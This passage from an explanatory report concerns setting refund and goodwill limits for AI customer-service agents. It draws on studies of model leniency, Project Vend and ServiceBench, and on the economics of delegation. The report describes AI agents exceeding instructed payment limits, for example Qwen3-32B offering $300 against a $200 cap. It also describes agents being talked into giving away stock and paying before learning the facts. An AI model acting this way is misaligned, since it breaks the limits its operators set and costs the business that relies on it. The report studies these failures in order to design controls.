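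| Authority | An executive privately approves an exception | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Personal gain | The employee's bonus depends on it | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

The published figures for Phi-4 and Qwen-3 are inconsistent. A model that complied in at most 26% of the plain scenarios and deviated in at least 68% could score no more than about 0.73 on this measure, but the results table lists their scores there as 0.85 to 0.97. Their reported tendency to break rules is therefore doubtful. Gemma 3's low scores match its reported behaviour.

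People and models responded differently to pressure. People's compliance fell to between 42% and 52%. They deviated most when someone in authority wanted the exception (33.4%), and their usual deviation rate nearly doubled, to 20.1%, when they stood to gain. GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-20b deviated for personal gain in only 0.6% to 4.0% of cases, but this matters little to the retailer because its agent earns no bonus. GPT-5's escalation rate is more useful to the retailer. Instead of deviating, GPT-5 escalated 31.3% of the plain scenarios and 54% to 72% of those with pressure. If the retailer's agent escalated 60% of the 400 disputes like the lamp case, the reviews would cost $1,440 a month, far less than the $8,000 lost by refusing them all.

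That caution may be partly due to the test's prompt, which offers escalation as one of three answers to a single written question. In the Amazon test, where models had to hold a conversation and settle it, only 16% of outcomes were escalations.

A few words describing the agent's manner also affected its decisions. Borkakoty and colleagues gave each model five personas in turn. The "direct" persona applied policy strictly and briefly, while the "very helpful" one put the customer's satisfaction first and might bend small rules. All four models refused most often with the direct persona and least often with the very helpful one. The effect was modest (0.19 on a scale where 1 would mean that persona alone determined refusals). When they refused less, some models gave more refunds and others escalated more. A retailer that asks its agent to be warm and accommodating may therefore change how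 it handles refund requests without noticing.

The clearest case of leniency comes from a small but real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In 2025 the AI developer and its partner Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run the shop, choosing the stock, setting the prices and answering customers in the office chat. Staff talked it into issuing numerous discount codes, and it gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. It offered employees a 25% discount although nearly all its customers were employees. When one of them pointed this out, the model announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was issuing them again within days. It also failed to take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15, which generosity doesn't explain.

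Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the second phase of an experiment in which an AI agent ran a shop, this time with newer models, better tools and a second AI agent as its manager. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but the manager tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. It refused more than a hundred of the shopkeeper's requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many. The leniency had largely shifted from discounts to refunds and store credits, so an owner who watched only discounts would have missed it. Anthropic notes that both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many of its blind spots. The shop began to make money, possibly in spite of the manager. Since the models, tools and instructions all changed, and the staff grew tired of asking for deals, the improvement cannot be attributed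 to any one cause.

The second phase used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, both since replaced by newer versions. A later AI-run shop suggests that keeping to a rule can still be difficult. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI manager of Andon Market in San Francisco dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The manager had forgotten the policy it wrote, and acted only after a reminder.

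### Paying before asking

Unlike a return request, which usually states what the customer wants, a complaint often begins with anger and only part of the story, and the agent has to find out the rest. Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, tested this with ServiceBench, a collection of 2,500 complaints about airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops, and ride-hailing and delivery firms, based on real exchanges between customers and companies on the social network X. The simulated customer knows the whole story and tells it gradually, while the agent starts with a short summary and the company's record. The agent may offer up to $200 of goodwill per case, separately from refunds and compensation, and is instructed to start with the lowest reasonable amount.

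The researchers recorded when three of the models first offered goodwill and what share of the relevant facts the customer had told them by then.

| Model | First reply | Second reply | Third or later | Never | Facts told before the offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 92.0% | 4.8% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 18.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.6% | 17.0% | 8.4% | 12.0% | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 30.8% | 48.2% | 9.2% | 11.8% | 26.0% |

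The last column understates how much information the agents had, since it leaves out the company's record. Even so, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which waited longest of the three, usually committed money after receiving roughly a quarter of the story. In one conversation, a hotel guest complained that nobody could turn off her shower and that she had to change rooms at one in the morning. In its first reply, DeepSeek-V4-Pro refunded $169, added $100 as goodwill and asked how the problem had affected her plans. She described an exhausting hike and asked why nobody could stop the shower. In its second reply, the agent confirmed the payments and wished her a smoother stay next time. She accepted the money but said she would have liked an explanation.

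Asking more questions helps only if they address what the customer wants. Another customer wanted to know why his hotel booking had vanished without notice. GPT-5 immediately offered him $30, then spent several more replies asking for details such as the room type and the pre-tax subtotal, although he had already made clear that he wanted an explanation.

To see how much the missing facts mattered, Ng and colleagues also gave agents the customer's whole story at the start. The agents then scored higher on how they treated the customer, how they ran the process and how well the outcome fitted the failure. Their average goodwill offer also rose moderately, so the early offers had been poorly informed but not too large on average. Most models also offered more for more serious complaints. GPT-5 offered an average of about $42 for mild complaints, $54 for moderate ones and $60 for severe ones.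 Ng and colleagues conclude that the models can recognise how serious a complaint is but handle the conversation badly, using money to close it quickly.

This helps explain why the biggest spenders were not the best at handling complaints. The table shows the results for retail. The handling score is the average of the three fairness scores, from 1 to 5, that GPT-5 gave as the judge.

| Model | Handling score | Customers who accepted | Average goodwill |
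|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.73 | 97% | $27 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.68 | 86% | $26 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.30 | 94% | $42 |
| GPT-4o | 3.02 | 78% | $31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.85 | 59% | $28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.67 | 82% | $11 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.46 | 52% | $30 |

Qwen3-32B spent about $16 more per complaint than DeepSeek-V4-Pro and scored lower. On 400 disputes a month, that would cost the retailer about $6,400. The scoring rules explain part of this pattern, because under them the judge should not reward generosity for its own sake. But customers did not always favor the more generous model either. GPT-4o mini offered almost three times as much as Llama 3.3 70B, and far fewer of its customers accepted the result. DeepSeek-V4-Pro dates from April 2026. The other six models are from 2024 and 2025, and their makers have all released newer ones.

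### What customers gain by pushing

Insistence worked best when people could invent their own tactics. Anthropic lent its AI shopkeeper to the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom for reporters to attack. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), the reporters talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and its entire stock.

Ng and colleagues varied their simulated customers from passive to assertive and from cold to warm. Highly aggressive customers could push agents into conceding too much. With passive customers, agents waited for information that the customers never volunteered. One conversation shows how an agent can teach a customer that refusing an offer produces a larger one. An airline customer had paid $399 for a lounge membership that she couldn't use on her trip. Qwen3-32B offered $50, then $200 when she objected. After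 two more objections it offered $300, which was over the $200 limit in its instructions. When she asked for the full price, it went back to $200. She left, saying that she would dispute the charge and complain to the regulator.

Customers' personality on its own made little difference. In the Amazon test, Borkakoty and colleagues compared the invented customers' personality scores with how far each result favoured the customer's aims over the company's interest. Extraverted and neurotic customers did slightly better (correlations of 0.08 and 0.11) and agreeable ones slightly worse (−0.05), but even the largest correlation explains only about 1% of the variation. Gender made no measurable difference, with refusal rates of 17.6% for women and 17.4% for men.

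These results are compatible because being excitable is different from refusing to accept a no. The retailer is at less risk from a rude customer than from a calm one who has learned that the third objection raises the offer. How often that tactic works against an ordinary service agent is unknown, since the most striking successes come from people Anthropic had invited to try.

### What guidance and training change

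Ng and colleagues tested two kinds of guidance that companies already give staff: a written procedure for handling the type of complaint, and a set of earlier cases with their decisions. Each cell below gives the handling score, followed by the average goodwill.

| Model | No guidance | Example cases | Written procedure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.45, $54 | 3.67, $52 | 3.92, $53 | 3.58, $50 |
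| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.50, $49 | 3.51, $42 | 3.90, $46 | 3.64, $44 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.98, $71 | 3.00, $71 | 3.40, $75 | 3.01, $65 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.41, $11 | 2.59, $19 | 2.84, $20 | 2.49, $9 |

Written procedures raised every model's score by at least 0.4. Example cases helped GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B somewhat, and barely helped the other two. Giving the models both worked less well than giving them the procedure alone. The researchers suggest the models may have struggled to reconcile general steps with particular precedents. Procedures did not reliably reduce spending, so an owner who wants to spend less needs something besides a better procedure. With a procedure, Qwen3-32B remained the most generous model and Llama 3.3 70B nearly doubled its offers.

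Anthropic's experience with its shop is consistent with this. In the first phase, the model quoted prices for metal cubes without research and sold them below cost. In the second phase, Anthropic made it check prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product. Quoted prices and waiting times increased and became more realistic. Anthropic considers this one of its most effective changes, more effective than the AI manager.

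The wording of the policy also matters. Borkakoty and colleagues replaced each vague clause with a definite rule and reran 80 of their return scenarios, which raised the scores for following policy by 0.26 on a five-point scale. They also tried binding the agent to a set resolution through a block of constraints in its prompt. On average, this did worse than the clarified policy on every measure, because it forced outcomes that contradicted the model's reasoning about the case. The retailer would probably do better to define what counts as evidence of damage than to order a refusal whenever a photograph is missing. However, the gain in quality scores does not establish that the models agreed with each other more often.

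Telling a model to think longer had mixed effects. GPT-5 handled complaints better when it reasoned step by step or planned first. Asking models to criticise and rewrite their own replies lowered the scores, and Ng and colleagues found that the rewriting often spoiled a reasonable first answer.

Further training substantially changed how a small model handled complaints. Ng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, which has roughly a quarter as many parameters as Qwen3-32B, first on 5,125 good replies and then on 1,018 pairs of replies in which they had marked the better one. On a separate set of complaints, its handling score rose from 2.95 to 3.47 after the first stage and 3.58 after the second, just above GPT-5's 3.44. Average goodwill fell from $86 to $51 and then $45, and the share of customers who left dissatisfied fell from 21% to 4%.

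The first stage improved every score. The second raised the score for how the agent treated customers from 3.39 to 3.69, but slightly lowered the score for whether the outcome was fair, from 3.68 to 3.60. The training examples came from conversations that had scored well in the same simulation, so the model may have learned partly what scores well with that judge and those simulated customers. A company would have to repeat the comparison on its own disputes before relying on it.

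### How far to trust a simulated customer

The disagreement in the Amazon test is the most reliable of these results because Borkakoty and colleagues directly compared the outcomes that the agents recorded. Quality scores require a judge, and they used another model, GPT-5.4. Its scores were within one point of human ratings 84% of the time but matched them exactly only 45% of the time. When Claude and Mistral models judged a sample of the same conversations, they mostly ranked quality in the same order, but their average scores ranged from 3.10 for Claude to 4.17 for Mistral. Such judges are therefore more useful to an owner for ranking two agents than for deciding whether either is good enough.

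Ng and colleagues had people with at least two years' experience in service work read 200 of the conversations, and these readers rated the simulated customers' realism at 4.12 out of 5. Correlations between the judge's scores and those of human raters were about 0.8. All four judge models tested favoured agents from their own model family, though GPT-5 did so least.

Dollar amounts were less dependable than rankings. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro replaced GPT-5 as the customer, the average goodwill offered by GPT-5 as the agent dropped from $53 to $36. Most agents' handling scores barely changed, although Gemini's rose by half a point. The retailer can use such a test to compare two candidate agents, but shouldn't use its dollar amounts for budgeting.

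Simulated customers also have no money at stake, don't tell friends which tactics worked, and don't return later with better ones. Anthropic's shop had real customers who did some of these things, but it was a single shop and they were employees who enjoyed tricking the model. Neither conversation test included human service staff for comparison. Kawarada and colleagues compared models with people, but those people were crowdworkers deciding imaginary cases in Japanese, with no manager to answer to. The studies can therefore show that one model is more lenient or erratic than another, but not whether replacing a trained clerk with a model would make the retailer's decisions worse.

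### Which fault to fix first

Not every agent is lenient, though leniency attracts the most attention. Claude gave away stock, while GPT-5 passed most decisions made under pressure to a superior and Llama 3.3 70B offered customers very little. Losses from leniency are the easiest to contain, because the owner can cap each payment and the monthly total. The caps have to cover every form of payment, or the agent may switch from discounts to refunds, as Anthropic's did.

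The evidence is firmest for inconsistency, which is unfair to customers with identical claims. Some of it comes from the policy. If the retailer decides that a $45 breakage claim needs no photograph, the agent no longer has to decide in each chat whether to ask for one. But clearer wording can't remove inconsistency where the agent has to judge whether someone is telling the truth.

Poor fact-finding is probably the most serious of the three faults in customer disputes, although the evidence on timing covers only three models in one simulation. A spending cap doesn't correct it, and even a clear rule gives the wrong answer when the agent applies it without knowing what happened. It may also worsen the other two faults. An agent that asks different questions in two chats will hear different facts, and one that asks nothing has little to offer except money. In the lamp case, before mentioning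 a refund, the agent should check the courier's record and ask when the customer opened the box and which part was broken. An honest customer can usually answer these questions easily, while a dishonest one has to invent details that the agent can check against the record.

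## Setting the limits in money, number and confidence

The $50 limit in the retailer's sorted decisions was a placeholder. The owner can defend a figure only if it reflects what a wrong decision costs. That cost depends on both the sum claimed and the chance that the claim is valid, so a limit in money needs a matching limit in confidence.

### Pay, refuse or ask a person

Let *q* be the probability that a claim is valid and *x* the sum claimed. If the agent pays, the retailer loses *x* when the claim is invalid, an expected loss of (1 − *q*)*x*. If the agent refuses, the retailer loses $40 in business when the claim is valid, an expected loss of 40*q*. A review costs $6. If we assume for now that reviewers are always right, the agent should pay, refuse or send the claim for review, whichever has the lowest expected cost.

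Paying costs less than a review when (1 − *q*)*x* is below $6, so the agent may pay alone up to

*x* = 6 / (1 − *q*)

| Probability that the claim is valid | Most the agent may pay alone |
|---|---|
| 50% | $12 |
| 80% | $30 |
| 90% | $60 |
| 95% | $120 |
| 99% | $600 |

For the $45 lamp, the agent needs to be about 87% sure before it pays without a review. Refusing costs less than a review only when *q* is below 15%, so a person decides everything in between. Claims under about $7 never justify a review, because the cheaper of paying and refusing always costs less than the $6 review.

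The 15% figure is based only on the retailer's loss. If the retailer also counted the $45 that an honest customer loses, refusing the lamp claim would cost 85*q*, and the agent could refuse only when *q* was below 7%. Under the retailer's tiers, a person already has to decide whether to refuse a claim because of a doubtful story, so in those cases the agent would use the calculation only to decide what to recommend.

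The engineer C. K. Chow analysed this kind of choice in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), a paper on machines that classify patterns. Such a machine can decline to classify a doubtful pattern, which engineers call the reject option. Chow showed that it should decline when its best guess is less probable than a threshold, which depends on how bad an error is compared with declining. At the retailer, a wrong payment costs more when the claim is larger, so the threshold, 1 − 6/*x*, rises with the sum. *Toward a Science of Intent* includes a general version, in which the required probability never falls as an action becomes more serious.

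The probability in that general version covers all four conditions of the delegation envelope together. If the agent is 97% sure of each condition and the four are independent, it is only 88.5% sure that all four hold, and its limit is $52. If it reported only its confidence in the evidence, the formula would let it pay $200.

### When 95% does not mean 95%

An agent is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 95 of every 100 claims it calls 95% certain are valid. If only 85 are valid, the agent will still pay claims of up to $120 without review, and each $120 payment will carry an expected loss of $18, three times the $6 cost of a review. The correct limit at 85% is $40. The same 10-point overconfidence does less damage when the agent reports lower confidence. An agent that reports 80% but is right 70% of the time will pay claims of up to $30, with an expected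 loss of $9 on a $30 payment.

An accurate model can still be badly calibrated, meaning that its confidence doesn't match how often it is right. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice exam questions with its accuracy. The two matched closely after the initial training on text, but much less closely after the further training that made the model a usable assistant. GPT-4 is long out of date, and exam questions have answer keys, which disputes lack, but the result is still a reason for the retailer to measure its own agent's calibration.

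The retailer can check the agent's calibration by having reviewers decide 100 disputes that the agent called 95% certain, at a cost of $600. About five of the claims would be invalid if the agent is calibrated, and about 15 if it is right only 85% of the time, so the retailer would seldom mistake one case for the other by chance.

This test compares the agent with the reviewers, who may be wrong themselves. If they believe nearly everyone, an agent that does the same will look well calibrated. To get closer to the truth, the retailer could ask a few randomly chosen customers to return their broken lamps at its expense.

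If the agent fails the test, the owner can ignore its stated confidence and use the measured share of valid claims in each recognisable group. For example, if 96% of claims with a courier's note of damage prove valid, the limit for that group is $150.

The wording of a policy can also change the limits. *Toward a Science of Intent* proposes measuring this by rewording the policy without changing its meaning and comparing the permitted actions before and after. The stability score is the fraction of the combined range that both wordings permit. If the agent would pay up to $50 under one wording and $40 under the other, the score is 0.8. A score well below 1 would mean that the limit depends partly on how the policy happens to be phrased.

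### When the reviewer can be wrong

Reviewers make mistakes as well. Let *r* be the share of valid claims that a reviewer refuses, and *f* the share of false claims that a reviewer pays. A review then costs 6 + 40*qr* + (1 − *q*)*fx*, and the agent may pay alone up to

*x* = (6 + 40*qr*) / ((1 − *q*)(1 − *f*))

If reviewers refuse 5% of valid claims and pay 20% of false ones, the agent's limit rises from $30 to $47.50 at 80% confidence, from $60 to $97.50 at 90%, and from $120 to $197.50 at 95%. The limit rises because the retailer pays the same $6 for a less reliable answer. But these error rates are invented, and a retailer that hasn't measured its own has no grounds for using the higher limits.

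In some cases a reviewer can't discover anything that the agent couldn't. A person who reads the lamp customer's messages and the courier's record, for example, may learn no more from them than the agent did. The $6 spent on review is then wasted, and the choice is between paying and refusing. Paying is cheaper when 45(1 − *q*) is less than 40*q*, which means when *q* is above 53%. So before sending a type of case to people, the owner should ask what they could find out that the agent couldn't. If there is nothing, it makes more sense to pay the plausible claims and cap their total.

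### An agent that leans generous

The rule so far concerns whether to pay a stated sum. When the agent also chooses the amount, as with a partial refund or a goodwill payment, it may tend to choose too much. Economists have studied this problem since 1977, when Bengt Holmström introduced a model in which a principal delegates a decision to a better-informed agent with different preferences. The principal can't pay the agent to choose differently and can only restrict its choices. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2011) describes the standard version. The right decision is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range, the agent always prefers a decision that is higher than the right one by a fixed amount *b*, and each side's loss is the square of the distance between the decision made and the one it wanted.

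Suppose the right remedy for a retailer's customer is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100, and that without a cap the agent always pays $30 too much. The squared loss is then 900. Paying everyone $50, with no discretion, would only reduce the expected loss to 833. The best cap is $70, which reduces it to 540. In the 40% of cases where the right remedy is below $40, the agent still overpays by $30, which contributes 0.4 × 900 = 360. In the other 60%, it pays exactly $70 while the right remedy lies between $40 and $100, so the average squared error is 300, which contributes 0.6 × 300 = 180.

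| Rule | Expected squared loss | Typical error (square root) |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 900 | $30 |
| Pay everyone $50 | 833 | $29 |
| Cap of $50 | 687 | $26 |
| Cap of $70 | 540 | $23 |
| Cap of $90 | 633 | $25 |

*Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) gives a general condition for the best cap, which is that it equals the average right remedy among the cases that reach it. Here the right remedies in those cases run from $40 to $100 and average $70. For any lean *b* up to $50, the same calculation gives a cap of 100 − *b* dollars, so a more generous agent gets a lower cap. If the lean is $50 or more, the retailer does best to pay everyone $50 and leave the agent no choice. If the agent instead leans $30 too low, the retailer should set a minimum payment of $30.

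A simple cap isn't always the best restriction. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, found that a continuous range of permitted choices is best when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. Anesi and Seidmann showed that the answer changes when only a few situations can arise. Suppose that the right remedy is always $0, $50 or $100, each equally likely, and the agent again wants to pay $30 more. The best simple cap is $100, with an expected loss of 600. If the retailer instead permits only payments of $4, $57 and $104, the loss falls to 27. Where nothing is due, the agent would like to pay $30, but it picks $4 because that is slightly closer to $30 than $57 is. The gaps between the amounts are wide enough that the agent never prefers the next one up. This is an argument for a short list of standard remedies wherever problems fall into a few grades.

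Ball and Gao also consider an agent that must make an effort to learn the facts. If its bias is small, the principal should forbid the amounts around the one it would choose without investigating, which gives it more reason to investigate. Service agents that offer money before hearing most of the story have a similar fault. But a language model doesn't avoid effort by not asking, at least not in the sense the theory requires, and the retailer can simply make it check the courier's record before it pays.

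### Where a language model does not fit

Holmström's agent has a steady preference, but language models reached different outcomes when researchers reran the same return request. If an agent's payments are right on average but each misses by $30, half too high and half too low, its squared loss is also 900, but a cap can't correct the underpayments. A language model's bias also changes with the customer's persistence and with a few words about the model's manner, so a value of *b* measured in one test may not hold in the next.

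According to *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, a principal who doesn't know agents' biases and minds large errors enough should give all agents the same cap, whatever their preferences, instead of offering a choice of terms. A retailer could therefore keep one cap across two different models, or when its supplier updates a model without notice.

The theory also assumes that the agent can't choose anything outside the permitted set. In the airline complaint described earlier, Qwen3-32B offered $300 although its instructions set a limit of $200. A cap has the calculated effect only if software blocks larger payments.

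Real remedies are not spread evenly from $0 to $100 either, but the retailer can still use Ball and Gao's condition to find a cap. It can take a few hundred past disputes in which reviewers set the amount and record what the agent would have paid in each. For any trial cap, it then averages the reviewers' amounts in the cases where the agent would have reached the cap. The cap is too low if that average is above it, and too high if the average is below it. The result reflects the reviewers' leanings. The owner should repeat the exercise whenever the model or its instructions change.

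### Visa's refund rules

Card networks already apply per-case limits on a large scale without a language model. Visa's Rapid Dispute Resolution (RDR) acts after a customer has complained to the bank but before the bank starts a chargeback, a forced reversal of the payment. According to Stripe's *How to create rules for RDR powered by Verifi*, a merchant can write up to ten rules, each with up to seven conditions. The conditions can refer to the card's issuing bank, the date, the amount, the currency, the order number, and two codes for the type of dispute. Visa checks the rules in order and automatically refunds the full amount if a dispute meets every condition of one rule. A dispute that matches no rule becomes a chargeback.

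For example, the retailer could accept any dispute that has code 13.3 (goods not as described or defective) and concerns a payment of $50 or less, made in dollars within the last 60 days. That would settle the lamp case without anyone judging the customer's honesty, but it would rule out a replacement or a partial refund.

A merchant may have reasons to accept claims it doubts. Verifi's *RDR is here*, a sales page from the Visa company that runs the system, says that disputes settled this way do not count towards the merchant's ratio of disputes to sales. Under the three-way rule, refusing then costs more than the customer's lost business, so paying becomes the cheaper choice at a lower *q*. Choosing the rules is still difficult. Verifi's *Limitless Chargeback Resolution Decisioning Capabilities* calls deciding which disputes to refund and which to fight perhaps the biggest challenge with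 such tools.

Each of the seven attributes describes a single transaction, so a merchant can't use them to write a rule such as "no more than two refunds per customer" or "stop at $2,000 a day". If 500 people dispute $49 payments on the same morning, the example rule will refund them all.

### Limits across cases

An agent with a limit of $30 per case and 10,000 cases a month could pay out $300,000 a month, five times the cost of having people review every dispute. The three-way rule keeps the expected loss below $6 per payment only if the agent's confidence is accurate. Because one agent handles every case, its confidence may be wrong in the same direction in thousands of them. The retailer therefore needs limits on the agent's decisions in total, as well as on each one.

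*Toward a Science of Intent* formalizes the general rule that a sequence of actions is permitted only if each action is permitted and the whole sequence meets further conditions, such as those on order, cumulative risk and separation of duties. A company might let the same person draft payments and approve payments, but not draft and approve the same one. At the retailer, five $30 payments to one customer could each be acceptable even if the $150 total is not.

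The figures below assume that the agent normally makes 2,000 payments a month, averaging $20. That comes to $40,000 a month, or about $1,330 a day.

| Limit | Figure | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Per case | $50, at 88% confidence or more | A single expensive mistake |
| Per order | Two attempts at the same claim | Customers who open new chats until one succeeds |
| Per customer | Two payments in 90 days | People who live off small claims |
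| Per day | $2,000 | A trick or a fault that spreads overnight |
| Per month | $50,000 | A slow drift towards generosity |

The limit of two attempts, though not set in money, cuts a persistent customer's chance of success from 65% to 19% at the one-in-ten approval rate assumed earlier for doubtful claims.

The daily limit is about 50% above the total for an ordinary day. If claims arrive independently, the total will rarely get that high by chance. It might in the weeks after Christmas, so the owner should raise the limit for those weeks in advance. Without a daily limit, people using a trick that spread on social media one evening could use up the whole monthly allowance by morning.

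Each total should cover discounts and store credit as well as refunds. When the agent reaches a total, it should escalate further claims rather than refuse them, because a customer with a broken lamp has the same rights on the 28th of the month as on the 2nd. It should do this even if the extra cases strain the reviewers.

### Claims just below the limit

Once customers learn that the retailer pays claims under $50 without a photograph, dishonest ones have a reason to claim $49. The probability *q* then depends on the limit. Suppose the retailer receives 200 claims a month of around $45, of which 180 are valid. At 90%, the three-way rule allows payments of up to $60, so the agent pays them all. Dishonest customers hear about this and submit 100 false claims of the same size. Now only 180 of 300 claims are valid, or 60%. The expected loss on each payment is $18, and the correct limit for such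 claims has fallen to $15.

The owner can look for this by comparing the number of claims just below the limit with the number just above it, and comparing both with the numbers from before customers knew about the limit. The owner also needs to count payments separately, because a generous agent can make them cluster even when claims don't. In the delegation example, the agent with a $70 cap pays exactly $70 in 60% of cases even though every customer is honest. Customers are probably responding to the limit if claims cluster below it, and the agent probably is if only payments do.

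Keeping the limit secret helps for a while, but customers can discover it by trying different sums. Random checks stay effective for longer. If the agent sends a random one in ten of the claims below the limit to a person, the checks cost an average of 60 cents a claim, and a false claim of any size might be checked. The retailer can also base the limit on facts that the customer can't easily choose, such as the price on the original order. It should add up claims from one order before comparing the total with the limit, or a customer with $90 of broken goods will learn to report two breakages of $45.

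### Whether generosity pays

A cap can be too low as well as too high, and a company might lose more business by compensating customers too little than it saves. *A Meta-Analysis of Organizational Complaint Handling and Customer Responses* (Gelbrich and Roschk, 2011) combined 87 studies of how customers react to compensation, staff behaviour, and the speed and ease of the procedure. The table gives the estimated effects in standardised units, where 1 would mean that a rise of one standard deviation in the company's response raises the customer's reaction by one standard deviation.

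| Customer's reaction | Compensation | Staff behaviour | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with how the company handled the complaint | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Overall satisfaction with the company | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Intention to stay a customer | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Intention to recommend the company | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.21 |

Compensation has the largest effect on every measure, but on loyalty it is only slightly ahead of a good procedure. Compensation here includes ordinary refunds, replacements and even apologies, so the result doesn't establish that a company gains by paying more than it owes. When the failure had cost the customer money, satisfaction with the handling depended mainly on a fair outcome. Polite treatment made a measurable difference only when the failure had not cost the customer money, though this comparison rests on just 13 samples.

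A second meta-analysis, *Do Complainants Appreciate Overcompensation?* (Gelbrich and Roschk, 2011), combined 17 experiments and found that refunds above the purchase price added much less to customers' satisfaction with how the company handled their complaint than refunds up to that price. The difference was marginal for overall satisfaction with the company. In the lamp case, the $45 refund probably improves the customer's opinion of how the retailer handled her complaint more than an extra $10 would.

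Researchers disagree about how much compensation is best. *How much is enough?* (Kenesei and Kolos, 2026) reviews estimates that range from 70–80% of the loss to a threshold of 120%. The lower estimates don't apply where the law requires a full refund. The paper also cites a study of overbooked hotels in which extra cash made guests more satisfied but no more likely to return. In Kenesei and Kolos's own experiments, people expected more money after more severe failures, and friendly staff improved the experience without replacing fair compensation.

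In the four studies of *What money can't buy*, overpaying brought no benefit beyond full compensation, and people thought less of whoever had overpaid them. Customers with a strong relationship to the firm may be an exception. *How a firm's best versus normal customers react to compensation* (Gelbrich, Gäthke and Grégoire, 2016) tested eleven levels of compensation from 0% to 200% in a hotel setting and found that satisfaction levelled off less among these customers.

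Nearly all of this evidence concerns what people say they feel or intend. *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho and colleagues, 2019) measured what customers spent. The experiment covered 1.5 million Uber riders whose trips had ended unusually late, typically by at least 10 to 15 minutes. An hour after the trip, riders received an apology by email, a $5 coupon, both, or nothing. The coupon alone raised spending over the next week by about 1.5%, after subtracting the discount. An apology without a coupon had no significant effect. After 84 days, the estimates for the four groups with coupons ranged from −0.6% to 1.1%, and only one was statistically significant. Three of the four researchers had worked for Uber.

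The coupon also cost much less than $5 in cash. In the first week, riders who received it without an apology used only about 30 cents more in discounts, on average, than riders who received nothing. Coupons sent at random times did significantly worse than coupons sent after a late trip.

The benefit disappeared when the apologies were repeated. After a second late trip, a second apology with a coupon made no significant difference to riders' spending. After a third late trip, a third apology with a coupon reduced spending, compared with riders who had also had three late trips but received only two apologies. The messages in this part of the experiment promised that Uber was working to do better, so the broken promise may have caused the drop, rather than the coupon. The result still supports the limit of two payments per customer, even without considering fraud, because by the third failure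 the customer needs someone to fix the cause.

A $10 goodwill payment has to preserve at least $10 of the retailer's future business to pay for itself. That is a quarter of the $40 the retailer loses by wrongly refusing a valid claim, even though this customer has already had her refund. An effect the size of the one measured at Uber would bring in far less than $10 unless she spent several hundred dollars soon afterwards. The retailer should therefore set a separate, much lower limit for goodwill than for refunds, perhaps a $5 credit towards the next order, and let a reviewer approve anything larger.

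## Writing instructions for judgement within the limits

A $50 limit stops the agent from losing much on one claim, but the agent also needs written instructions in the delegation policy to decide whether the $45 lamp calls for a replacement, a refund or a reviewer. The policy's author can write a rule, such as "refund if the item cost under $30 and the customer returns it within 30 days", which fixes the answer before the case arrives. The author can instead write a standard, such as "be fair to loyal customers", and leave somebody to decide later what "fair" and "loyal" mean.

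### Rules and standards

Lawmakers face the same choice, and *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the work that each option requires. Rules take more work to write, because the author has to think through the cases in advance, while standards take more work to apply, because the people they govern, and then the officials who enforce them, have to interpret them in each case. A rule is therefore the better choice when the same question comes up often.

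Suppose a good rule for claims like the one for the lamp costs $3,000 in staff time to write, and a standard costs almost nothing. A clerk's time costs $6 per claim when applying the standard and $1 when applying the rule. The rule saves $5 a claim, so it pays for itself after 600 claims, or six weeks at 400 claims a month. An agent can apply either for a few cents. If the standard costs 5 cents more per claim because the agent reasons for longer, the rule pays for itself only after 60,000 claims, or more than twelve years.

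This apparent case for standards leaves out mistakes. If the agent wrongly refuses one more claim in 50 under the standard than under the rule, each claim costs another 80 cents on average in lost business, and the rule pays for itself in about nine months. Software makes a standard cheap to apply but doesn't ensure accurate or consistent results. When an agent does the work, the main reason to write a rule is to prevent errors rather than to save time.

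Kaplow also separated when a law gets its content from how detailed it is, so a rule can be elaborate and a standard can be short. Clerks forget elaborate rules, but an agent can check five conditions almost as easily as one, so the retailer can use more detailed rules than it could with human staff. It can also produce them more cheaply. Before launch, the agent could decide 100 invented cases under the standard, and a manager could correct the answers for $600, at $6 a case, and write down the pattern.

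Detailed rules still fail in cases that nobody foresaw, and AI developers have the same difficulty with their models. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, and generally favours good judgement over strict rules. It makes exceptions where errors are severe, where judgement may not be robust enough, and where the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. Goodwill payments fall under the last of these. The airline customer got from $50 to $300 by objecting, because the agent treated its $200 limit as negotiable. This is a further reason to fix goodwill amounts by rule and leave to judgement questions such as whether a customer's account is consistent.

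More capable models will still need instructions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's public description of intended model behaviour, argues that intelligence alone can't settle which trade-offs to make, and that ambiguity does more harm as models become more capable and act more independently. An agent can't deduce how much the retailer would pay to keep a customer, however clever it is.

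### What the document has to contain

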